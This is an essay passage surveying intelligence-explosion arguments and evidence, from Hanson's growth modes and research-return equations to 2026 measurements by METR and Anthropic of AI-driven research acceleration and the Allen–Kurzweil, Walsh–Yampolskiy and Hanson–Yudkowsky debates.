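Robin Hanson made an early attempt in an article for *IEEE Spectrum*'s June 2008 special report. He treated human history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate. By his estimates, it doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming sped up growth nearly 300-fold and industry 60-fold. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines that could do human work cheaply, because human time is scarce in every part of the economy.

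Economic output has an agreed unit, which Kurzweil's milestones lacked. But Hanson was extrapolating from only two jumps, and there are no economic records from the hunting era. His scheme also doesn't explain why a third jump should resemble the first two, and it doesn't require any machine to improve itself.

Later that year Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the subject on Overcoming Bias, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might improve itself and leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected improvements to come from many teams and spread through trade, as most had in the past. They argued mostly from historical analogies, and neither had a measurement that could change the other's mind.

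In 2013 Yudkowsky moved closer to Hanson's field, economics, with *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He distinguished an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, and asked how much extra thinking a mind gets back when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking, and whether that return shrinks as the process goes on. Part of his evidence was the human brain, which grew to more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's in a few million years. He saw no sign that the later gains had taken evolution much longer than the earlier ones, and inferred that returns do not diminish steeply.

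This evidence is indirect because natural selection improved human brains, rather than humans redesigning their own. Yudkowsky also did not quantify the returns. He wanted researchers to write down possible curves and discard those that do not fit history. Economists already had a suitable equation.

### The condition for acceleration

In the economics of growth, a common way to describe research is

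dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of a technology, in this case AI capability, R is the research effort at a given moment, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to parallel effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they are only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a constant effort raises capability by the same percentage every year. If β = 1 and λ = 1, each doubling of capability takes twice as much work as the one before.

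While people do the research, R depends on how many of them the companies hire. Good's argument starts when AI does the research. Suppose, then, that research effort grows in proportion to capability, so that R can be replaced by A:

dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^(1 − β) = A^(1 + λ − β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate rises with capability if λ is larger than β, meaning that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. This ratio is the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

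Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Take λ = 1 and r = 1.25, which makes β = 0.8. The factor is 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. The times add up to 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … = 7.7, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. If r = 0.8, then β = 1.25 and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer. The table gives the total time, counted in lengths of the first doubling:

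| Increase in capability | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold | 7.3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 1,024-fold | 24.6 | 10 | 5.8 |
| About a million-fold | 164 | 20 | 7.2 |

Growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1 and exponential when r is exactly 1. When r is below 1, growth slows but never stops. At r = 0.8, capability still rises with the fourth power of time, so even growth that falls short of an explosion could change the world a great deal. The values in the columns stay fairly close for the first few doublings, so it is hard to tell from a short record which column describes the world.

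Some critics expect returns far below the threshold. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, suggests that designing machines may be like chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence at time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. In the equation above, a straight line corresponds to r = 0.5 when λ = 1. Nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, according to the post, which concludes only that Good was wrong to call the explosion unquestionable.

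The equation also needs a unit for A, and most earlier attempts to measure intelligence failed for lack of one. Researchers usually avoid this problem by defining capability in terms of research effort. If better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, A has doubled. This is a real quantity, but it includes improvements in the researchers' ability only if someone can estimate how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth.

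### Chips, experiments and waiting

The assumption that research effort grows in step with capability favors a runaway loop, because AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. A simple correction is R = A^α × K^(1 − α), where K is the computing power available for experiments and α is the weight given to thinking. If K stays fixed, effort grows only as A^α, and the condition for acceleration becomes α × r > 1. With r = 1.25, a weight of 0.7 gives 0.875, which is too low for acceleration. A company can buy more chips, but then some of the acceleration comes from its spending rather than from the feedback loop.

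This correction may be too mild, since it assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If some experiments are unavoidable, research cannot go faster than they can be run. But good researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments.

Forethought estimates that developers need about three months to train a new leading model, one reason it considers an extremely sudden explosion unlikely. If r = 1.25 and the first doubling takes six months, the first five doublings should take slightly less than two years and the sixth should take three months. From then on, training time would slow progress unless developers shortened the runs, improved models without retraining them, or got more than one doubling from each run. In Forethought's later paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence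 Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines the same difficulty in the step from one AI system to its successor. For capability to reach infinity at a finite date, the time between generations has to shrink towards zero. Growth equations allow this but don't include a mechanism for it.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis rather than a random one. An agent with an intelligence of 1 can be at most ten times as fast as one with an intelligence of 0.1, however many dead ends there are. When each test took 100 units of time, as in a physical laboratory, even the most intelligent agent needed 902 units to make every discovery. It needed 9.4 units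 in a digital setting, where each test took one unit.

Luuk built the fixed testing time into the model, so the result does not rule out a cleverer agent inventing a faster test. It does show that an agent can be far quicker than its rivals and still be slow in absolute terms, a distinction people often miss. Luuk accepts that digital work has much faster loops. Most AI research is digital, though a training run that lasts for months is more like a slow laboratory test.

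### Economies, chips and a doomsday for population

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in revised form in 2021. He asked whether the vast fall in the price of computing could speed up growth across the whole economy. On the demand side, people would have to spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these became cheaper. If that share shrank, industries with slow productivity growth, such as care and construction, would hold down average growth. On the supply side, machines would have to replace workers easily enough for capital's share of income to rise and productivity growth to speed up.

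Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Capital's share of income had been rising, as his theory required, but productivity growth had not accelerated. The trends that did fit his theory pointed to a singularity about a century or more away if they continued. His data come from before AI systems could do much research, and a feedback loop inside a few companies would take time to appear in national accounts. His tests are therefore evidence against the claim that an economic singularity was already under way, but much weaker evidence about what automated research would do.

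Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research more directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, after adjusting for researchers' pay. Across the United States economy, this research productivity had been halving about every 13 years. Growth continued only because the country kept adding researchers.

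David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made such findings central to his case. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold.

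The last example is weaker evidence against a feedback loop than it sounds, and arguably supports one. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings over those 43 years. Keeping up that pace took eighteen times the effort, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, so r was about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a feedback loop. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives an r of roughly a third, which would be far too low to sustain one. A fall in research productivity shows only that β is above zero, whereas the singularity depends on whether β is above λ.

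Thorstad replies that an r of 5 for chips cannot be transferred directly to intelligence. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of tens of millions in half a century, but he doubts that computers became tens of millions of times more intelligent in any sense that would help the singularitarians' case. He adds that past returns may not last, since many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s.

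Thorstad also thinks the burden of proof lies with advocates. He attacks the strong claim that growth stays exponential or faster until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. He cites a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. He says it should be uncontroversial that such a hypothesis is false, though he accepts that some weaker economic claims deserve serious attention.

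*Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an advocate's post on the EA Forum, puts the probability of gross domestic product growing by well over 10 per cent a year at about 60 per cent, mainly because such growth follows if AI trends continue at anything like their current rates. On this view, the burden is on sceptics to explain why the trends should stop.

Thorstad gives world population as an example of a growth trend that stopped. For much of the twentieth century, it grew exponentially or even hyperbolically. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the record and calculated that population would become infinite in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is about eight billion. The example shows that a hyperbola can fit past data well and still predict badly, but not that AI's growth will stop in the same way. Nor does it show that AI's growth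 will stop before it has changed a great deal, since world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975.

### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate r for AI itself in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which asked what would happen if AI took over all the work of developing AI. They concluded that feedback from software alone could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly.

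For these estimates, researchers measure software progress by recording how much computing power programs need to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a certain accuracy at recognising pictures. This avoids the need for intelligence scores. If the computing power required halves while cumulative research effort doubles, r is 1. If it falls to a quarter, r is 2. Earlier work by Epoch AI had found values above 1 for computer vision and slightly below 1 for the chess program Stockfish.

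In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from about 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. With λ = 1, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before at the bottom of this range, and 39 per cent less time at the top. The central value favours an explosion, but the range includes both a quick fizzle and a very fast takeoff.

More data of the same kind may not narrow the uncertainty much. Over the years studied, companies hired more researchers and also gave them far more computing power. Because both rose together, it is hard to tell how much progress each produced. A software explosion depends on what would happen if the number of researchers kept rising but computing power did not. The historical figures also describe human researchers, who may duplicate each other's work either more or less than thousands of copies of one program would.

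The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical estimate in 2026. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it also cost more. Their economic model suggested that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. How much less likely depends on the size of the effect, because r can be high even when costs are rising, as in semiconductors.

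*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR and seven other economists, models several ways in which AI might accelerate AI research. In a July 2026 note on the paper, Cunningham and his colleague say they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term (METR, 2026). Some people use it for any feedback in which better models help make new ones, others only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others for AI development without people. The group instead broke the loop into separate links and asked how strong each one was. The most uncertain link was how much a more capable model speeds up researchers' discovery of better algorithms.

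They gave several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle, including shortages of data and of computing power for training or experiments. Another was that AI might become good at research without becoming equally good at anything else. They found none of these reasons overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They described their own numbers as a loose first draft and listed facts that AI companies could release to improve the estimates.

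### Naam's missing factor of five to ten

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam gave a more definite estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in Noah Smith's newsletter. He wrote that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where a loop becomes self-sustaining at 1. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress in AI, and thinks narrow superintelligence already exists in games and the most formal parts of mathematics.

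Part of Naam's case comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was much the same in July as over the first seven months of the year. Using Epoch AI's benchmark index, Naam calculated that one of OpenAI's recent models should manage coding tasks of about four hours at the same success rate. Real research therefore looked about 16 times harder than the benchmark suggested.

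Naam admits that this comparison involves different kinds of task. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while a research task at OpenAI may depend on knowledge that the person who set it never wrote down. A person may also step in to save time when the model would eventually have succeeded. Even so, the figures are good evidence that AI could not yet run a research programme alone, because such a programme involves many connected tasks and a failure in one can spoil the rest. They are weaker evidence about how much faster people work with AI's help, since a researcher who corrects a model every 15 minutes may still finish much sooner than one working without it.

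Naam's estimate and Forethought's do not necessarily conflict, because Forethought considers what happens once AI does all the research, while Naam starts from data on systems that still need people. But he expects diminishing returns to continue even after full automation, and doubts that such automation would lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the change could come suddenly. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI went from unreliable addition to a claimed solution of a famous open problem in about three years. He says much of the work in both fields consists of persistently trying many fairly accessible ideas. If Patel is right, a flat record in July 2026 is weak evidence about the following July. His comparison is weakest where AI research needs expensive experiments,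 because mathematics doesn't need them.

### What the companies counted

OpenAI and Anthropic have the best data on the question, and by 2026 both were publishing some of it. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's research work by how much of it Claude, its AI model, does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks, but that the company recorded none that Claude completed fully autonomously.

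How much Claude speeds up research also depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude helps with the rest too, or lower, because people have to check its work.

Lines of code have a similar problem. Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what this means for research productivity (Kwa 2026). He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, applied several standard economic models, and found in all of them that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if output depends equally on code and on everything else, and only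 code increases, then eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. The assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before is especially doubtful, since AI can make code longer without making it more useful.

The companies have also surveyed their staff. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey gave little evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It had reason to distrust such answers, because in an experiment with early-2025 AI tools it had found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI on their own projects but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then,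 but the experiment still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed.

In the public version of its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. The unredacted text was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy used a factor of two as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models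 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Outsiders inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined Anthropic's records of training, computing power, headcount and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

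The main measurement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

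The index's arbitrary zero and unit do not affect this ratio, but uneven spacing would. If a point near the top of the index represents less real progress than a point lower down, part of the acceleration comes from how Epoch and Anthropic built the scale.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR said the lower figure may reflect Anthropic's older scores being too low, or its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given in Anthropic's own document for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that the public could not yet use. This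 may help explain why Naam, working from public data two months earlier, had seen no acceleration.

METR's finding that progress sped up is more secure than its conclusion that AI was the cause. It was confident that growth in training compute had not accelerated, which rules out the most obvious other explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People still directed the research, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

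The staff's own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of an earlier model a few months before. Infobae adds that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because they came from quick, informal polls and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. If both figures were right, researchers would be producing about 12 times as much to make the models improve twice as fast. That could happen if computing power for experiments were the main constraint, or if much of the extra output had little value.

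Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

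Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill. Others, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected that the public version lacked rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding does not answer the objection about spending, because training compute that grows at the same rate as before can still produce much of the underlying progress, even though it does not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

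A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. Suppose AI tools doubled Anthropic's research effort once and then brought no further gain. With λ = 1, progress would at first double in speed, then slow towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find. In the first year, this would look much like the start of a runaway loop. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the pace kept rising because of AI's contribution rather than because the company had bought more chips. METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in its final view.

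## How do advocates and sceptics argue, and where do their arguments meet?

Measurement has not yet settled whether AI's improvement will run away, so both sides rely heavily on argument. They usually write for readers who already agree with them, but a few times an advocate and a sceptic have answered each other directly. Those exchanges make it easier to see which premises they dispute.

### The complexity brake

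In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay against Kurzweil, in *MIT Technology Review*. It came out in the week of that year's Singularity Summit in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Allen and Greaves thought a singularity "might one day occur" but expected it to be "a very long time coming".

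"The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, argues that the law of accelerating returns is an assertion that past rates of progress predict future ones, rather than a physical law, and that such laws work "until they don't". It also argues that a singularity around 2045 would require far more capable software as well as faster hardware. Allen and Greaves thought that writing this software required a scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to acquire.

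Most of the essay explains why that understanding would come slowly. Breakthroughs in brain science are irregular, and new theories sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. Allen and Greaves also described a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In an example quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

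AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds three routes to human-level software in the essay: understanding the brain, copying it or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long. Copying the brain requires knowing how its parts behave as well as scanning them. Building an equivalent from scratch depends on AI research, which did not seem to be improving exponentially, and they expected the complexity brake to slow it too.

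Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was paraphrasing, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer these objections, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), quotes the rest of his answer at length.

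Kurzweil defended his law by comparing technology to a gas. Each particle moves unpredictably, yet the gas obeys the laws of thermodynamics very precisely. He argued that single projects are likewise unpredictable, while price-performance and capacity follow regular paths. The comparison shows that irregular parts can produce a regular whole, but not that they do so in technology. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of a vast number of similar particles, and they can repeat the experiment, whereas the history of technology has happened only once.

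Kurzweil also said that Allen had confused a method with a trend, since under Kurzweil's law each method runs out and another replaces it. This is a fair answer about computing, where he had a long series of prices. But Allen and Greaves were asking how well we understand cognition, which has no unit of measurement, so he could not answer them with a similar series.

The two sides disagreed most concretely about the brain's design. Kurzweil took Allen to be saying that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. He called this impossible because such a design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, while the genome holds only tens of millions once its repetitions are removed. He concluded that the brain's 100 trillion or so connections must come from repeated patterns, including about a billion pattern recognisers in the cortex. He had used the same inference against PZ Myers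 the year before, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had already questioned how much the genome's size reveals about the brain's complexity.

Kurzweil's figures limit the length of the genome's instructions for building a brain, but not the difficulty of understanding the brain, because a few short rules can produce very complicated behaviour. He also conceded that experience adds significant information, so the circuits of an adult brain could all be different even if the genome is short.

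Both men assumed that AI requires an understanding of the brain. Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain blindly, and said that researchers should learn how its neurons and modules work and use this to guide AI. Cannon (2011) challenged the shared assumption in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand.

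Cannon had brain scanning in mind, but his general point has held up better than Allen's premise. Developers built today's language models by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, without first working out how people think, and they still cannot fully explain how the models reach their answers. Allen had said that AI could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A commenter on *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* replied that by the time a program could manage this, "Strong AI is likely not to be far off". Ordinary chatbots now make such inferences easily, but people still disagree about whether this means strong AI is near.

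Allen and Greaves may still be right that brain science will not be finished by 2045, but that no longer tells us much about when AI will match people. Kurzweil was right to expect AI to advance quickly, but his reply explains little of why it did. AI Impacts thought Allen and Greaves's essay gave too little support for its central claims for anyone to judge them. Arguing that progress is slow and that there is far to go does not show that a field will miss a particular date unless someone has measured both the speed and the distance.

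### Six objections, ten years on

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is an unusual sceptic because he expected machines to surpass people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) said that he and many of his colleagues expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that a machine able to redesign itself would then become exponentially more intelligent and exceed people by orders of magnitude. He regretted that the subject's association with life extension and transhumanism had distracted from this question.

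The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied in 2018 with *The Singularity May Be Near*. He went through Walsh's six arguments and came to a similar conclusion, except that he thought a singularity more likely. He knew the objections well, having written a 2015 paper on the limits of self-improving software. Both titles contain "may", so the two claims are compatible. The two men differed mainly over how strong the arguments are, so each argument is worth comparing with what AI has done since.

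In his first objection, the "fast thinking dog", Walsh adapts Vinge's example to argue that computers will not become intelligent simply by getting faster. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he saw no clear way to replace these with a higher clock speed. He is right about speed alone, since running the programs of 2016 on faster chips would not have turned them into today's models. But developers also used the extra computing power to train larger networks on more data. In a few months of training, a model processes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Computing power has therefore supplied some of the experience that Walsh doubted it could replace.

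The next objection is that advocates treat human intelligence as a special threshold, which Walsh thought resembled the belief that the sun goes round the earth. Human ability varies widely, and he asked whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. He also found the usual defence circular. Advocates say humans are special because they can design new intelligence, but advocates still have to show that people can design an intelligence capable of starting a runaway process.

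AI in 2026 partly supports Walsh, because it has not passed human level in everything at once. Models do some mathematics better than almost anyone and still fail at research tasks that a person would finish in an hour. But a feedback loop needs AI that can do part of the work of improving AI, and that share can rise gradually without crossing a single threshold. Human ability still matters in practice, because people do the rest of the work and limit its pace.

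Walsh considered his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. It separates the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at doing tasks. Chalmers had written that once machine learning produced human-level AI, people would probably soon improve the learning algorithm, and Walsh asked why that should be likely. Deep learning had become much better at recognising speech and images, but this had not improved deep learning itself. Researchers had made every advance in the method with their own intelligence. He added that people, too, find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn.

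The factual part of this argument is now the most outdated part of the paper. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under supervision, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration there to AI. But the distinction is still useful, because a model can do set tasks well without being equally good at the work that produces better models. That would help explain why Naam found OpenAI's models so much weaker at real research than their benchmark scores suggested.

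Walsh's fourth objection is diminishing returns, which McDermott had already raised against Chalmers. If a system starts at 1 and its improvements add ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, it never reaches 2. Walsh cited the early AI researchers, who made quick progress on easy problems and then got stuck, and he borrowed Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. He wrote that even if AI systems improved exponentially, the problems they have to solve might get harder faster.

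Ramez Naam put a number on this objection in a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. His calculation does not account for how much work the team could do. A team with an intelligence of 1 did 2² = 4 units of work to build an AI with an intelligence of 2. The AI works twice as fast, so in the same time it can do 8 units and build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or 2.83, which is 41 per cent higher than its own.

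Naam's conclusion still holds after the correction. The next machines in the series reach 3.36 and 3.67, and none passes 4, because a machine at 4 would need the whole period to design another machine at 4. If each machine could build on earlier work and had unlimited time, intelligence would rise in a straight line. This straight-line growth corresponds to a feedback strength of 0.5, well below what an explosion requires.

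Nobody knows whether the real difficulty follows a square law. METR's time horizons show that improvement in the models' results has not slowed. But companies were also spending more and more, and Walsh's objection is about the return on each unit of effort. Estimates of that return are still too imprecise to refute him, so this is the objection advocates most need to answer.

Walsh then argued that intelligence may have limits. Some would be physical, like the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity, as with Dunbar's number, an observed relation between brain size and social group size in primates, which suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He left open whether human intelligence is close to the limit or far below it. Chess programs have long played better than any person, so in at least some fields the limit is above human ability, but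 their success is little evidence about fields in which people have to wait for experiments.

The last objection comes from the theory of computation. Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that exponential growth in computing power barely helps, and no program can solve certain others. If a problem with *n* items takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Walsh conceded that AI researchers usually get by with rules of thumb that work well enough, though he thought these have limits too.

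This is true of every computer, but it proves little about an explosion, because a machine can far surpass people without solving the worst cases. For example, no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but this limit does not rule out proving a particular statement. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that others have since verified it.

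### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of precedent

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on far more than Kurzweil and Allen did. Both thought machines would eventually outdo people and expected the world to change very fast afterwards. They disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else, and about what kind of evidence bears on that question.

Hanson took what forecasters call the outside view, which means finding a class of similar past events and expecting the next one to resemble them. His class was the great speed-ups in economic growth. Farming and industry had spread among many groups, and no group had kept the gains to itself, so he expected the same of intelligent machines. Teams would buy, sell, copy and leak their improvements, and even if the world economy doubled every month or so, most of it would take part in the growth.

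Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for familiar cases. Students predicting when they will finish a thesis, for example, do better to ask how long other students took than to add up their own plans. But he denied that an AI rewriting itself belongs in the same class as farms and factories. Throughout that economic history, the human brain had stayed much the same while people used it to improve almost everything else. For such an AI, he thought, a forecaster has to reason from causes and accept rough conclusions.

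Hanson replied that this left too much room for untested theories. Economists have checked their ideas about growth and the spread of innovations against many cases. Yudkowsky had devised his concepts of optimisation and recursion for an event that nobody had seen, so there was no way to know whether they worked. Hanson wanted people to test such ideas on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones.

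Yudkowsky then offered a precedent of his own, the arrival of humans. He argued that an observer who had long watched evolution would have had no reason to expect one species to transform the planet so quickly. Hanson credited this largely to people's ability to share what they learn, which fit his picture of many cooperating parties. Each man could therefore use the same event to support his view, depending on which of its features he thought important.

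Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart hoped his laboratory would use better tools to think better, then use that thinking to make still better tools. Hanson pointed out that the plan sounded like a runaway loop but never gave the laboratory any great lead over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was mostly missing, because tools like the mouse don't redesign their users' brains.

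Yudkowsky also argued that a real self-improvement loop was unlikely to run at a pace convenient for people. The process would fizzle out if each improvement brought too little further improvement, and explode if it brought more than enough, so steady growth would require returns almost exactly on the boundary. This is a good argument about the long run, and it agrees with the growth equations, but it is less reliable about any particular decade because a loop close to the boundary can look steady for a while.

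Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what makes a mind powerful, and this is the part of their debate that later events can best test. Hanson thought it was mostly a great deal of knowledge, and praised Cyc, a project whose staff type common-sense facts into a computer. Yudkowsky expected more from a few deep insights into how to build a mind. Large language models fit neither view neatly. They need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson would have predicted, but they learn from it by a general method instead of having staff type it in. They also need expensive chips, which makes it harder for a small project to get far ahead of everyone else.

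Hanson has the better record so far on the central question, since several companies make leading models and copy one another's ideas. This doesn't settle the question, because Yudkowsky was describing what would happen once an AI did most of the work of improving itself, and no AI does that yet.

### Trends, causes and comparisons

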